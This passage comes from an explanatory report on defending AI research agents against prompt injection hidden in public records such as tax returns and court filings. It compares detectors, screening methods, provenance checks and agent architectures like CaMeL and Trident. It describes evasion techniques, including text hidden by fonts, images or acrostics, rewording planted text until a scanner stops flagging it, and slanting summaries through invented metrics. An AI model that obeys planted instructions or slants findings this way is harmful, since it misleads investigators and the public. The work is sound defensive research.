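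OCR errors limit this method. If the software misreads 2 percent of the words on a 500-word page with no hidden text, the comparison shows ten missing words, about as many as a short command contains. A screener can ignore scattered single words and look for unbroken runs, but a smudged scan or a complicated table can also produce long runs of errors.

### Detectors that look only at wording

A wording detector, usually a small model trained on examples of attacks, reads the extracted text and estimates whether it contains an instruction to an AI model. It could in principle catch Marrow Bay's lines on Schedule O, which a check for hidden letters would miss because the lines are visible.

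Long documents are difficult for these detectors. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on research papers, résumés, email threads and code changes, most of them thousands of words long. The planted text claimed to come from someone in authority, such as the organisers of a conference. The table gives the range of results across the four kinds of document.

| Detector | Clean documents wrongly flagged | Planted documents missed |
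|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT-based; known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DeBERTa-based; embedding-based | 0% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |

PIShield looks the most usable because it raised no false alarms. But Liu and colleagues made only 100 documents of each kind, and no false alarms in 400 documents is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 0.7 percent, which would mean about 7,000 false alerts in a collection of a million documents.

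Other tests found the same trade-off. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one commercial detector flagged 4.2 percent of harmless text but caught only 8 percent of indirect injections, while another caught 99.8 percent of attacks but flagged 82.4 percent of harmless text. Some developers report false-alarm rates below 1 percent, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that they test their detectors on data that matches the training data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) focuses on harmless text that resembles an attack, because detectors often block such text. Court records contain plenty of it, and some rulings now quote planted instructions.

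A detector does better if it can examine a PDF's structure as well as its text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that Prompt Guard, given only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of hidden instructions. Their own detector, which also used the file's structure, missed two of 973 planted files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean ones, or 4 percent. Their accuracy figures imply that nearly all 78 were among the 973 clean files matched to the planted ones, so about 8 percent of that group were wrongly flagged. All the test files were computer-generated, and none were scans. When the planted message was an acrostic, spelled out by initial letters, the detector scored the planted file higher than its matched clean file only 42 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

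### What gets past each method

The table compares the four methods on the kinds of planting that matter for public records. The entries are judgments based on how each method works and on the tests above. No study has run all four on the same files.

| Planted content | Font and position data | Text layer against OCR | PhantomLint | Wording detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | Usually caught | Usually caught | Caught if the wording is familiar | Sometimes caught |
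| Hidden argument or false statement | Usually caught | Usually caught | Mostly missed | Mostly missed |
| Different words through an altered font | Missed | Usually caught | Caught if the wording is familiar | Sometimes caught |
| Hidden text in a poor scan | Usually caught | Easily lost among OCR errors | May be lost or cause false alarms | Sometimes caught |
| Command in ordinary type | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught |
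| Command inside a picture | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed unless OCR runs first |
| False statement in ordinary type | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A picture has no text layer, so there is nothing to compare with the OCR result. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) notes that low-contrast words inside an image can be invisible to a human examiner and unreadable by tools without OCR, yet readable by a model that accepts images. Sending the model page images instead of extracted text removes most hidden letters, but it doesn't remove words inside pictures. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which words placed in an image misled models or gave them instructions.

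No hidden-text screen would flag Marrow Bay's "no" on its Form 990. A clean result means only that the screen found no hidden text, and an investigator who treats it as a sign of honesty is worse off than before running the screen.

### Hidden text with an innocent explanation

Most hidden text in official records is probably harmless. A program that treated all transparent text as suspect would set aside every word of a scanned contract with a searchable OCR layer, leaving the model nothing to read. Running OCR again on the page image usually solves this, because the transparent words should match the words in the image, and only those that don't match need attention.

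PDFs also contain descriptions of charts and photographs for people who use screen readers. These descriptions differ from the visible text by design, so the OCR comparison will flag them. A screener can check whether each description fits its picture, but this requires a person or a second model.

Text under a black box may be a failed redaction. If the screening software copies the covered words into a review log, it could expose the name of a witness or patient whom the filer tried to protect. Logs of suspect text therefore need restricted access, even when the document is public.

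Some hidden instructions are deliberate but not dishonest. Murray found a preprint whose hidden text asked AI reviewers to include an odd phrase, so that its writers could tell whether a reviewer had used AI. *IntraGuard* (2026) describes a system that lets a conference's review committee add hidden text to submitted papers for a similar reason. One version places the text directly beneath the printed words in the same font size, so a check for odd sizes or positions would miss it. This hidden text comes from the committee, not from the person named on the document.

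### 1,019 alerts for 19 planted documents

Even a very accurate screen produces mostly false alerts when planted documents are rare. Suppose a registry holds 1 million documents, 20 of which contain planted hidden text. The screen detects 95 percent of planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean ones:

true alerts = 20 × 0.95 = 19

false alerts = 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The registry gets about 1,019 alerts, of which 19 flag planted documents. If each alert takes five minutes to check, a reviewer needs about 85 hours to check them all.

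Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving detection, since even a screen that caught every planted document would find only one more. At the 4 percent false alarm rate that Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector reached, one person would need more than a year and a half to check the 40,000 false alerts. A rate of 0.01 percent would produce only about 100.

Many false alerts will have the same cause. If an accounting program leaves the same line of tiny print on every return it produces, a reviewer can dismiss thousands of alerts together, provided the hidden words are identical.

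An investigator who screens only what her agent is about to read will get fewer false alerts. With 50 files on one charity and the same false-alarm rate, she has about a 5 percent chance of getting at least one. If one such investigation in a hundred includes a planted file, roughly one alert in six will be genuine. That is still too few to justify accusing anyone based on an alert alone, but she can easily check every alert.

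### Who should check the alerts

Current wording detectors are often confident when they are wrong, so it is risky to reduce human review by letting them decide the clear cases and sending people only the doubtful ones. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 inputs. With false alarms held to 1 percent, the detectors caught between 0.9 and 12.5 percent of attacks. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 rated the attacks it missed as 98.9 percent likely to be harmless, on average, so a reviewer who saw only the doubtful cases would never see most of them.

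Lan and colleagues also paired three of the detectors with a second AI model as reviewer. To miss no more than 1 percent of attacks, each detector had to send more than 91.8 percent of inputs to the reviewer, and each pair still wrongly blocked over 40 percent of harmless inputs. Attacks made up 88 percent of the test, far more than in any public record, so the share sent to the reviewer would be different there. But the result shows that a second model isn't a substitute for a human reviewer.

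A reviewer should first establish whether the text is hidden and whether it has an ordinary cause, and then ask the filer about it. CIJMG suggests that judges ask a party whether its petition contains a hidden prompt before fining the party for contempt. But it also offers a sample prompt that tells a judge's AI tool to draft a finding against the party, with the maximum fine, whenever it detects an injection. A busy judge might sign that draft even if the hidden text came from a faulty scan. A bar association may also suspend the lawyer while it investigates, as Rondônia's did.

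### Courts, registries or the agent's operator

Courts and registries are well placed to screen documents, since they hold the original file and one check can serve every later reader. An article in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), a collection of Brazilian legal research, gives courts another reason to screen. It argues that hidden commands are more serious when they go undetected, because a command that works shows that the court accepted an AI tool's output without properly reviewing it.

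A registry should label flagged documents and still publish them. If it withheld all 1,019 in the example, it would suppress about 1,000 honest filings, and anyone investigating the other 19 filers would lose the evidence. Few registries outside the courts seem likely to start screening soon, since many now check little beyond format and completeness.

The agent's operator, such as a newsroom or an audit office, needs to screen documents even if the public registry already does. Two programs can extract different text from the same PDF, so the registry's check may miss text that the operator's model will receive. The registry may also belong to the institution under investigation. An auditor examining a town hall's purchases can't rely on the town hall to report hidden text in its own contracts.

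Users without technical staff can ask the model to screen documents. The state court in Acre has endorsed instructions that users paste in at the start of a session, according to CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026). The model looks for signs such as false claims of authority and invisible characters, warns the user, and in serious cases withholds its draft until the user confirms. This costs nothing and works with any chatbot, but the model may receive only extracted text, which doesn't show which parts were hidden. The results also depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a model acting as a detector caught from 11 to 93 percent of indirect injections, depending on which of four prompts the researchers used.

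A filer can test a document against any public tool before submitting it. Marrow Bay could download PhantomLint and reword its hidden paragraph until the program stopped flagging it. An operator can make this harder by using a private list of phrases to flag, or by comparing the text visible on each page with the page's text layer. Rewording doesn't defeat that comparison because the hidden text still isn't visible on the page.

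## What signatures, filer identity and corroboration can establish

The Marrow Bay Relief Fund's false "no" on its Form 990 would pass any check of where the form came from, because the fund filed it, its treasurer signed it, and nobody has altered it since. An investigator still needs to establish these facts, because she can't accuse the fund of lying on a form until she knows the fund filed it.

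People often call a record "authentic" without saying what they mean. The table separates four things an investigator might want to know about the return.

| Question | Main tools | What the answer would be for Marrow Bay |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file that the office published? | The office's digital signature, or a fresh download from its website | Yes, the IRS released this return |
| Who submitted it? | Identity checks and account records | Someone authorised by the fund |
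| Has it changed? | Hashes, version logs and independent archives | No, the false answer was there from the start |
| Is it true? | Records from independent sources | No, the fund paid the director's brother's firm |

### How a digital signature works

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) publishes laws, regulations and other federal documents on its GovInfo website and signs the PDFs. According to GPO's *Digital Content Solutions*, the signature lets readers verify who signed a document and that nobody has changed it. This works even if a stranger emails the PDF to the reader.

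The signature depends on a hash, a short code that Brazil's National Council of Justice recommends for preserving suspect passages. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any length and is designed to make it practically impossible to create a second file with the same hash.

A hash can't show where a file came from. If an office posts the hash beside the file, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A signature solves this with a pair of linked values. As GPO's authentication policy explains, a private key creates the signature and a public key verifies it. The process has five steps:

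1. GPO calculates the hash of the finished PDF.
2. It uses its private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature from the hash.
3. It attaches the signature to the PDF, along with a certificate that names the signer and contains the public key.
4. The reader's software calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
5. The software traces the certificate back to an organisation that it already trusts.

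Without the last step, a forger could create a new pair of keys and a certificate in GPO's name. GPO's training slides compare the certificate to a driving licence, which people accept because they trust the state that issued it. In the slides' example, Adobe vouches for GeoTrust, a company that issues certificates, and GeoTrust vouches for the Superintendent of Documents, the GPO official whose name is on the signature.

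GPO promises only that nobody has altered a document since GPO released it. Suppose Marrow Bay's director falsely told a congressional committee in writing that none of the fund's suppliers had ties to his family. If GPO published the hearing, it would sign his statement with the rest, and the signature would be valid.

The signature is also lost when software prepares the document for a model. According to older GPO guidance, archived by the University of North Texas, text copied out of a signed PDF does not carry the signature. Printing the PDF to a new file also removes the signature but keeps the visible GPO seal. An agent that reads page images could therefore see the seal on a doctored copy and treat it as proof of authenticity. The agent's software should check the signature on the original file before extracting any text, then store the result and the file's hash with every passage.

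Most records in this kind of investigation have no digital signature to check. PDFs from PACER and charity returns in the IRS's bulk files generally lack one. Downloading a file from the official website gives weaker assurance than a signature, because the encrypted connection shows the investigator where the file came from but leaves nothing in the file that would convince someone else later. She can record the date, the web address and the file's hash so that others can download the file again and compare, unless the office has since replaced it.

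### Version logs, archives and content credentials

A signature remains valid after a document goes out of date. If an office publishes a correction, software will still accept the signature on the old PDF, and the old PDF won't contain a reference to the new one. An investigator needs a version log to find out what changed.

A publisher can make such a log hard to rewrite by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. Suppose an official deletes a contract from the March version of a city's spending data. This changes March's hash, which is part of April's entry, so April's hash changes too, and so on up to the latest entry. Anyone who wrote down the latest hash before the deletion will notice the difference. But if nobody outside the city kept a copy, the official can recalculate the whole chain and leave no trace.

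The Council of the District of Columbia publishes its laws with Git, a program that links versions by their hashes, and Estonia has used linked hashes to protect several state registers since 2012. Many open-data sites show only the date of the latest update.

Copies can serve the same purpose as a log. GPO's *Digital Preservation* describes regular checks that stored files haven't changed, and at least two archival copies in separate places. These protect against disk failures and many kinds of tampering, but GPO controls all the copies. An investigator who doubts the publisher needs an archive run by someone else, such as the Internet Archive. The UK's National Archives copies other government bodies' websites, and Harvard Law School's library released a copy of more than 311,000 datasets from Data.gov in February 2025. Researchers used archived copies like these to find the unannounced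 changes to US health datasets.

An archive shows only what its software collected on the days it visited. It may miss a change that lasted a week, and it often misses records that appear only after a user fills in a search form, as on many court and company registers.

Content credentials attach a signed history to a file, usually a photo or video. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, sets the standard. A camera or editing program records what it did to the file, adds a hash of the content, and signs the record. If someone later crops the photo, the editing program can add another signed entry. The BBC began showing credentials on some of its news material in 2024. In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and its Australian, British and Canadian partners encouraged organisations to adopt content credentials.

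The standard also covers PDFs, but tax offices, courts and company registers don't appear to attach credentials to the filings they publish. If they did, the credentials would be most useful for photographs in court exhibits. Many websites strip credentials out when someone uploads a file, so their absence proves little. Credentials on an invoice wouldn't settle much either, because they could correctly show that the caterer's bookkeeper created it on 3 March even if the firm never delivered any food.

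### EDGAR Next

A signature from the publishing office doesn't identify the person who submitted the document. The US SEC has tightened its controls on who can file through EDGAR, its public filing system, with a reform called EDGAR Next.

The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024) requires a company to name account administrators, who choose who can file for it and confirm the list every year. Each of these people needs a personal login from Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, with a password and a second step such as a texted code. The rule has applied to all filers since 15 September 2025. The SEC discontinued the old passwords and passphrases on 19 December 2025, according to its *Adoption of Updated EDGAR Filer Manual* (2026).

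People aren't allowed to share these logins, because the SEC wants to know which individual took each action. But a login doesn't prove anyone's legal name, because the SEC uses Login.gov's basic service, which asks only for an email address, a password and a second authentication step. Login.gov also offers a stricter service that checks documents such as passports and driving licences.

The SEC's *Keep Filing—Enroll in EDGAR Next Now* (2025) told companies with EDGAR accounts that they could move to the new system without notarised documents. They had to enter their existing codes instead, so a thief who had stolen a dormant company's codes might have been able to enrol it.

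The reform mainly protects real companies from people who break into their accounts. It would do less to stop a fake takeover bid like the one for Avon in 2015, which came from a firm that didn't exist, although SEC staff can refuse an application for a new account. The reform's effect is hard to measure because, as GAO noted, the SEC analyzed costs and benefits only qualitatively, so there is no forecast to compare with the results.

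An outside investigator also sees less than the SEC does. The first ten digits of a filing's serial number identify an EDGAR account, and the submitter selects which account appears there, according to the SEC's *EDGAR Next Beta (Test) Environment Updated* (2025). That account may belong to an agent who files for many companies, and an investigator can't tell from the number who logged in.

### Identity checks at Companies House

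The UK's reform goes further than the American one because it checks people's identities as well as their logins. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90 percent of live companies had complied by 18 November 2026, a year after the checks became mandatory. The registrar had verified more than 12 million appointments. Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) puts compliance at 88.1 percent on 11 November and reports that another 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement.

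The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, or about one for every 160 verified appointments, and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people who control companies. These figures show that the register has become more accurate, but they don't separate fraud from spelling mistakes, and they can't include anyone who abandoned a fraudulent registration because of the checks.

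In September 2026 the Insolvency Service announced the first prosecutions of directors over unverified identities (*Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*). Companies House plans to add a note to the public register when someone misses the legal deadline for verification.

The checks don't yet cover everyone who can put text on the register. Companies House had planned to require identity checks from spring 2026 for people who file documents on a company's behalf. *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*, by the British law firm Knights, reports that the registrar postponed this requirement until at least November. The registrar's announcement that month lists directors, people who control companies and members of limited liability partnerships, but not people who only file documents.

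This gap could matter more than the last 10 percent of companies. When someone filed 800 false forms about repaid loans for 190 companies in early 2024, checking the companies' directors would not have helped, because the forms came from someone else's account.

### What identity checks cost

To verify their identity online, directors in the UK need a photo document such as a biometric passport from any country or a British driving licence, according to Companies House. They must also give their current address and the year they moved in. Someone without these documents can use an authorised agent, who may charge a fee. In a Companies House survey, 86 percent of customers found the process straightforward, but the survey may have missed people who gave up before becoming customers.

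Identity checks are a reasonable burden for someone who wants to run a company, since the company can borrow money and sign contracts in its own name. They are harder to justify for someone who wants to comment on a draft rule. A worker at a chemical plant may know that a proposed safety standard wouldn't work but fear losing her job if she explains why. An immigrant without legal status may have the most direct knowledge of how a detention rule operates. If agencies demanded identity documents, many such people would stay silent, while a lobbying firm could easily find employees who have them.

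An agency could verify commenters privately and publish their comments without names. This would prevent impersonation like that in the net neutrality docket, but commenters would have to trust the agency not to leak their names. The SEC lets whistleblowers who want a reward submit tips anonymously through a lawyer, and it doesn't learn their identities until it is ready to pay them.

Identity checks are most useful when a filing can change someone else's legal position, as a false lien or a false loan repayment does. They are less useful for arguments, which a reader can judge without knowing who wrote them. An investigator can use an anonymous tip about Marrow Bay's caterer as a reason to look at the company register, without treating the tip as evidence. An identity check would not help with the fund's tax return, because everyone already knows who filed it.

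### Genuine filings with false contents

In August 2026 the SEC sued 38 supposed investment advisers over forms they had filed with the agency. The SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) alleges that they listed offices in Colorado where they had no presence and phone numbers that were dead or belonged to unrelated businesses. The advisers also claimed that one of two accounting firms had audited their funds, but neither firm appears in any public registry of accountants.

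Websites promoting some of these entities displayed fake certificates of SEC registration. According to the SEC's *ERA filing scams*, the certificates carried the real file numbers that the entities received when they filed their forms. An agent that looked up one of those numbers could have found a matching entry on a government website and concluded that the adviser was legitimate. The SEC warns investors that filing a form doesn't mean a firm is registered.

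Checking the filing's contents with a phone call or a search for the auditor would have exposed the fraud, but confirming its origin would have made the fraud more convincing, because the forms were on file. The SEC has since removed the forms, which protects investors, but later investigators will need archived copies.

Knowing who filed a document helps an investigator judge some of its claims. If Marrow Bay had answered "yes" to the question about business with relatives, proof that the charity filed the document would make that answer strong evidence, because charities rarely report conflicts of interest that don't exist. A "no" is weaker evidence, since a charity hiding a conflict would also answer "no".

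The made-up group of 10,000 charities from earlier shows how much weaker a "no" is as evidence when the filer has a reason to lie. Of the 9,760 charities that answered "no", 60 were lying. An investigator would put the chance of such business at 3 percent before reading a charity's answer, and at about 0.6 percent after reading a "no". But if she has reason to think that this director is stealing, and that 95 percent of such directors would lie on the form, the "no" would hardly change her estimate, because she would expect that answer whether or not the charity had such business.

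### Three records or one record copied twice

Other records can test the denial, but only if they have their own source of information. Suppose the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the director's brother owns the catering firm, which is a probability of 20 percent. She then finds the claim in a former employee's lawsuit, a newspaper article and a watchdog group's profile of the fund. Suppose also that each record is four times as likely to contain the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the three are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 4:

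odds = 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 16 to 1

probability = 16 / (16 + 1) ≈ 94%

Now suppose that the newspaper and the watchdog group both copied the claim from the lawsuit without checking it. They would have printed it whether or not it was true, so their versions add no evidence and multiply the odds by 1:

odds = 1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, or 1 to 1

probability = 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%

An agent that overlooked the copying would expect about one such finding in 17 to be wrong, but half would be. Many real cases fall between full copying and full independence. If the reporter also phoned one of the caterer's suppliers, the article might double the odds, which would raise the probability that the finding is right to 67 percent.

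The factor of 4 is an assumption, and nobody has measured such factors for lawsuits or tax returns. The calculation is still useful because the gap between 94 and 50 percent comes entirely from the copying. An agent that reports "three sources confirm" without checking for copying has assumed the 94 percent figure.

Repeated denials raise the same problem. In the group of 10,000 charities, a "no" reduces the odds of business with relatives by a factor of five. An agent that treated ten years of returns as independent would reduce the odds by a factor of nearly ten million. But a director who lied in the first year would probably give the same answer in the next nine, so ten returns provide little more evidence than one.

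### How an agent can trace copies

An agent can begin with the sources that each document cites. If the newspaper article cites the lawsuit and the watchdog's profile cites the article, the agent can trace the claim back to the former employee and count all three as one source. It should also record when each version first appeared, since the article can't have copied a lawsuit filed a month later.

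When writers don't cite their sources, shared wording suggests that they copied from each other or from a common source, and shared mistakes are stronger evidence. Suppose the lawsuit misstates the $400,000 payment as $440,000, and the article and the profile also give $440,000. Three people who had each seen the accounts might agree on the correct figure, but they would be unlikely to make the same error by chance. In its case against the 38 supposed advisers, the SEC alleges that their ownership structures and figures were identical or nearly identical to those of many other such firms. A program comparing the forms could have detected this before anyone visited an address in Colorado.

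These comparisons can miss copied documents and wrongly match independent ones. A language model can disguise copying by rewording each version, as with mass comments. Independent documents can look alike because they use the same form or template, which caused many of the false matches in The New York Times's search for duplicate Epstein pages. When the agent can't find a record's source, it should say so, for example by reporting that it found the claim in three places but could trace it to only one. To do this in a long report, it must keep each sentence linked to its original source.

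The agent should also ask how each writer could have known what they wrote. A former employee who paid the caterer's invoices may have seen the brother's name on them. The people who run a website listing thousands of charities have probably never seen an invoice from any of them, however professional the site's page on Marrow Bay looks.

### Records made by people with opposing interests

Two matching records are more convincing when the filers had opposing incentives. A company that deducts a payment from its taxable profit gains by overstating it, while the company that receives the payment gains by understating it. If both report $400,000, the figure is probably right unless they colluded. If they report different amounts, the agent can investigate the discrepancy without first deciding which company to believe.

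The earlier study of telemarketers' fees compared records of this kind. Wherever both sides' records are public, an agent could run the same comparison and list the largest differences for a person to check.

At Marrow Bay, however, the payer and the payee may have the same interests. The director and his brother both benefit if nobody notices the catering contract, so matching records from the fund and the firm are weak evidence that the price was fair or that the food arrived. An agent that looked only for records from a payer and a payee would count the match as strong confirmation, so it should first check whether the two share owners, officers, addresses or family ties.

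The investigator needs a record from someone who gains nothing by protecting the brothers. If the brother is getting divorced, his wife has a reason to list the catering firm among his assets. A bank that lent the firm money will have wanted to know who owns it. The former employee's interests also oppose the brothers', but he has a reason to exaggerate, so his lawsuit alone shouldn't settle the matter.

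The fund's reply to that lawsuit could be more useful than the lawsuit itself. In US federal courts, a defendant generally has to admit or deny each allegation, and most allegations it doesn't deny count as admitted. If the employee alleges that the director's brother owns the caterer, and the fund's lawyers admit it, the investigator has that fact from both sides of the dispute. She can compare the admission with the "no" on the tax return, and the fund will find it hard to dispute either document.

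## Agent designs that limit the harm

Screening misses instructions in ordinary type, and an investigator won't find an independent record for every claim. Some developers therefore assume that planted text will eventually reach a model, and they design the agent to limit what the text can do. These designs are good at stopping actions that the user never authorised but weaker against slanted findings, which are what a filer such as the Marrow Bay Relief Fund wants.

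### Marking documents as data

The simplest measure is to label the filer's words. With a technique called spotlighting, software marks where outside text begins and ends so that the model can distinguish it from the user's question. Developers can also train a model to follow instructions only from a reserved part of its input, or to rank instructions by source. *Security of Deep Research Agents* lists several systems that use these methods.

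*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that training models to rank instructions lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and that researchers tested the method mainly on models that weren't part of working agents. Better-worded developer instructions can't remove the remaining risk either. Microsoft (2025) similarly says that the risk exists whenever an attacker controls part of what the model reads.

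Labels don't help with the fund's false "no", which the model already treats as data.

### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the filer's words away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. Suppose an investigator tells an agent to find Marrow Bay's latest return, look up the owners of its largest suppliers in the company register, and email the results to her editor. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as using a planning model that reads only the user's request. Here, that model writes a short program to fetch the return, extract the suppliers' names, search the register for each name, and email the results.

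Ordinary software then runs the program. At the extraction step, it gives the return to a second model, which can read the text but has no tools. That model sends back the names, and the software stores them. If a planted line instructs the agent to email the investigator's notes to the fund's lawyers, the attack fails because the model that reads the line can't send email and the planning model never sees the line.

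The line could still corrupt a stored value. If the program took the editor's address from a document, the reading model might return the lawyers' address instead. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each action, the software checks the action and these records against a rule, then allows or blocks the action. One rule might allow email only to addresses that the user typed.

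Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software, CaMeLoT, maps every path the program could take and tests the map against rules, including rules about the order of steps. For example, an investigator could require every path to search the company register before writing a finding about suppliers. If a path skips the search, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe programs because it simplifies loops.

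### The cost of a fixed plan

Few investigations follow a plan that someone could write in advance. A reporter who opens the fund's return to list its suppliers may find that it mentions a lawsuit and need to read about the lawsuit next. CaMeL's planning model can't add that step, because it never receives the text of the return.

*Trident* (2026) measures this drawback on 45 tasks that require an agent to read outside text. In 43 of them, the text determines part of the plan. The table shows results under attack for two models from 2025. *Trident* avoids newer models because they resist the usual test attacks, which would have made the designs hard to compare. FIDES is another design that hides untrusted text from the planning model. For designs that ask for the user's approval, the figures assume the user approved everything.

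| Design | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

CaMeL blocked every attack but completed fewer than one task in ten. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, its rules denied a harmless action because the action depended on untrusted text. In another 377, the reading model failed to extract what the program needed. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL cost about five times as much per task as the undefended agent, but still only about six cents.

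Trident's developers wrote these tasks to test the problem that their own system addresses, so CaMeL was likely to do badly on them. But in their tests it also did badly on AgentDojo, a widely used set of tasks in which the plan seldom depends on what the agent reads. With GPT-4.1 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 42 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 83 percent for the undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable. Different models and settings may explain part of this disagreement.

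*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that it is hard for existing defences to be trustworthy, useful and fast at once. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), developers have so far applied designs like CaMeL only in simple settings with a few well-defined actions. This gives an advantage to investigative agents that only search a database of filings and open documents, because their work is closer to those settings than web browsing is.

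### Limiting what the planning model can learn

Trident lets the plan change but limits how much information from untrusted text reaches the planning model. The planning model can send the reading model questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. Free text stays hidden from the planning model, which can still place a summary in a report without reading it. A third model writes rules based on the user's request and the administrator's standing policy, and ordinary software enforces them.

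The software also counts how much information each answer could carry. A question with k possible answers costs:

cost in bits = log₂ k

A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among eight spending categories counts as three. An administrator limits the total bits from these answers to β and the total from other signals, such as whether an action succeeded, to σ. If everything except the planted text stays the same, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. If the two limits add up to ten bits, the maximum is 1,024.

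The typical task in the tests used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. Even 24 bits would allow nearly 17 million courses of action, so the limit offers little reassurance on tasks like these. The developers set the limits too high to stop anything in the main tests, and they credit the results to the sealed text, the rules and the user's approvals.

When under attack, Trident requested user approval about once per task. Across four models, 3.4 to 4.8 percent of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything, and none succeeded when the user rejected every request that displayed the attacker's action. The success rate with real users will fall between these. Fewer than one request in ten displayed such an action, so a user who has approved a long run of harmless requests may stop reading them. Trident cost 10 to 24 cents per task, compared with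 at most 4.5 cents for the undefended agent.

*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which one agent explores freely and sends only short hints to the agent that acts. This arrangement reduced successful attacks in tests but has no mathematical guarantee.

### Attackers who keep trying

Persistence helps an attacker most against defences that depend on a model's judgment. *Security of Deep Research Agents* reports that attackers who adapt to such defences have repeatedly broken them. Google generates variants of each new attack and retrains its defences on them, so the defences need continual updates.

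Rules that ordinary software enforces hold up better. Trident's developers ran an automated search for attacks on their system and wrote others to exploit its design, including one meant to flood the user with approval requests. The strongest attack succeeded 10 percent of the time when the user approved everything. Every successful attack first showed the user the attacker's action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that it doesn't matter how persuasive the planted text is if the agent can't carry out the forbidden action.

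### How a slanted summary gets through

That principle works for actions because someone can list the forbidden ones. The standard goal in this field, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), is to protect confidential data and consequential actions, such as payments and messages, but a misleading summary involves neither.

Suppose the investigator asks a CaMeL agent to summarise Marrow Bay's spending. The planning model writes a program that fetches the return, has the reading model summarise it and puts the summary in a report. The reading model follows the planted instructions, calls the spending ordinary and leaves out the suppliers. The program still runs as planned. The software has recorded that the summary came from the return, but it allows the summary into the report because the user asked for it. A rule that kept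 untrusted text out of the report would also block accurate summaries. Trident has the same weakness, and its developers acknowledge that it doesn't stop misleading summaries or judge whether a document is true.

A corrupted value can also mislead the investigator. If the reading model returns a florist's name instead of the caterer's, the agent will search the register for the florist and find nothing wrong. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts corrupting a value as a successful injection, even if the agent takes only planned actions.

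The fund's false "no" is a single bit of information, but it ends the inquiry if the plan is to search the register only when a charity reports business with relatives. The investigator can avoid this by having the agent search the register regardless of the answer, and a check like CaMeLoT's could enforce that.

Filers may also influence what an agent looks for. Marrow Bay, for example, could fill its annual report with a "community meals index" on which it does very well. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes an experiment in which the attacker invented a measure for comparing the options, without writing any instructions. The attacker's option became the top choice in 16 to 28 percent of reports. Injection detectors missed the invented measure, and so did a defence that tied the research to the original question. Tagging claims with their sources preserved the quality of the reports,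 but an attacker could get around the tags by spreading the measure over several websites.

### INDRA's closed document sets, tags and quotation checks

Akselrad and Proctor say that the outputs of INDRA, the Stanford archive tool, are "designed to be checked rather than trusted".

A researcher using INDRA first chooses a set of documents. The model can't search the web or add documents during the session, so a company can't influence the answer by publishing a new web page. The set can hold up to 500,000 tokens, or roughly five scholarly books. Akselrad and Proctor chose this limit because, without INDRA's safeguards, the model's quotation accuracy fell from 96 to 61 percent as its context window filled to a million tokens.

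INDRA also tags statements that go beyond the documents, with one tag for background knowledge from the model's training and another for interpretation. If INDRA held Marrow Bay's records, the $400,000 payment would appear with a link to the return, while a remark that the payment looked ordinary should carry the interpretation tag. A script adds the background-knowledge tag to any claim it can't find in the documents, so that tag doesn't depend on the model reporting its sources accurately. The interpretation tag seems to depend on the model following its instructions, which a planted line might disrupt.

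The script, which contains no language model, also checks every quotation in an answer against the OCR text before releasing the answer. It allows for scanning errors and removes quotations it can't match. Akselrad and Proctor compared INDRA with Claude Sonnet 5, the model it used, on the same documents.

| | INDRA | Claude Sonnet 5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotations | 0 of 3,643 | A handful |
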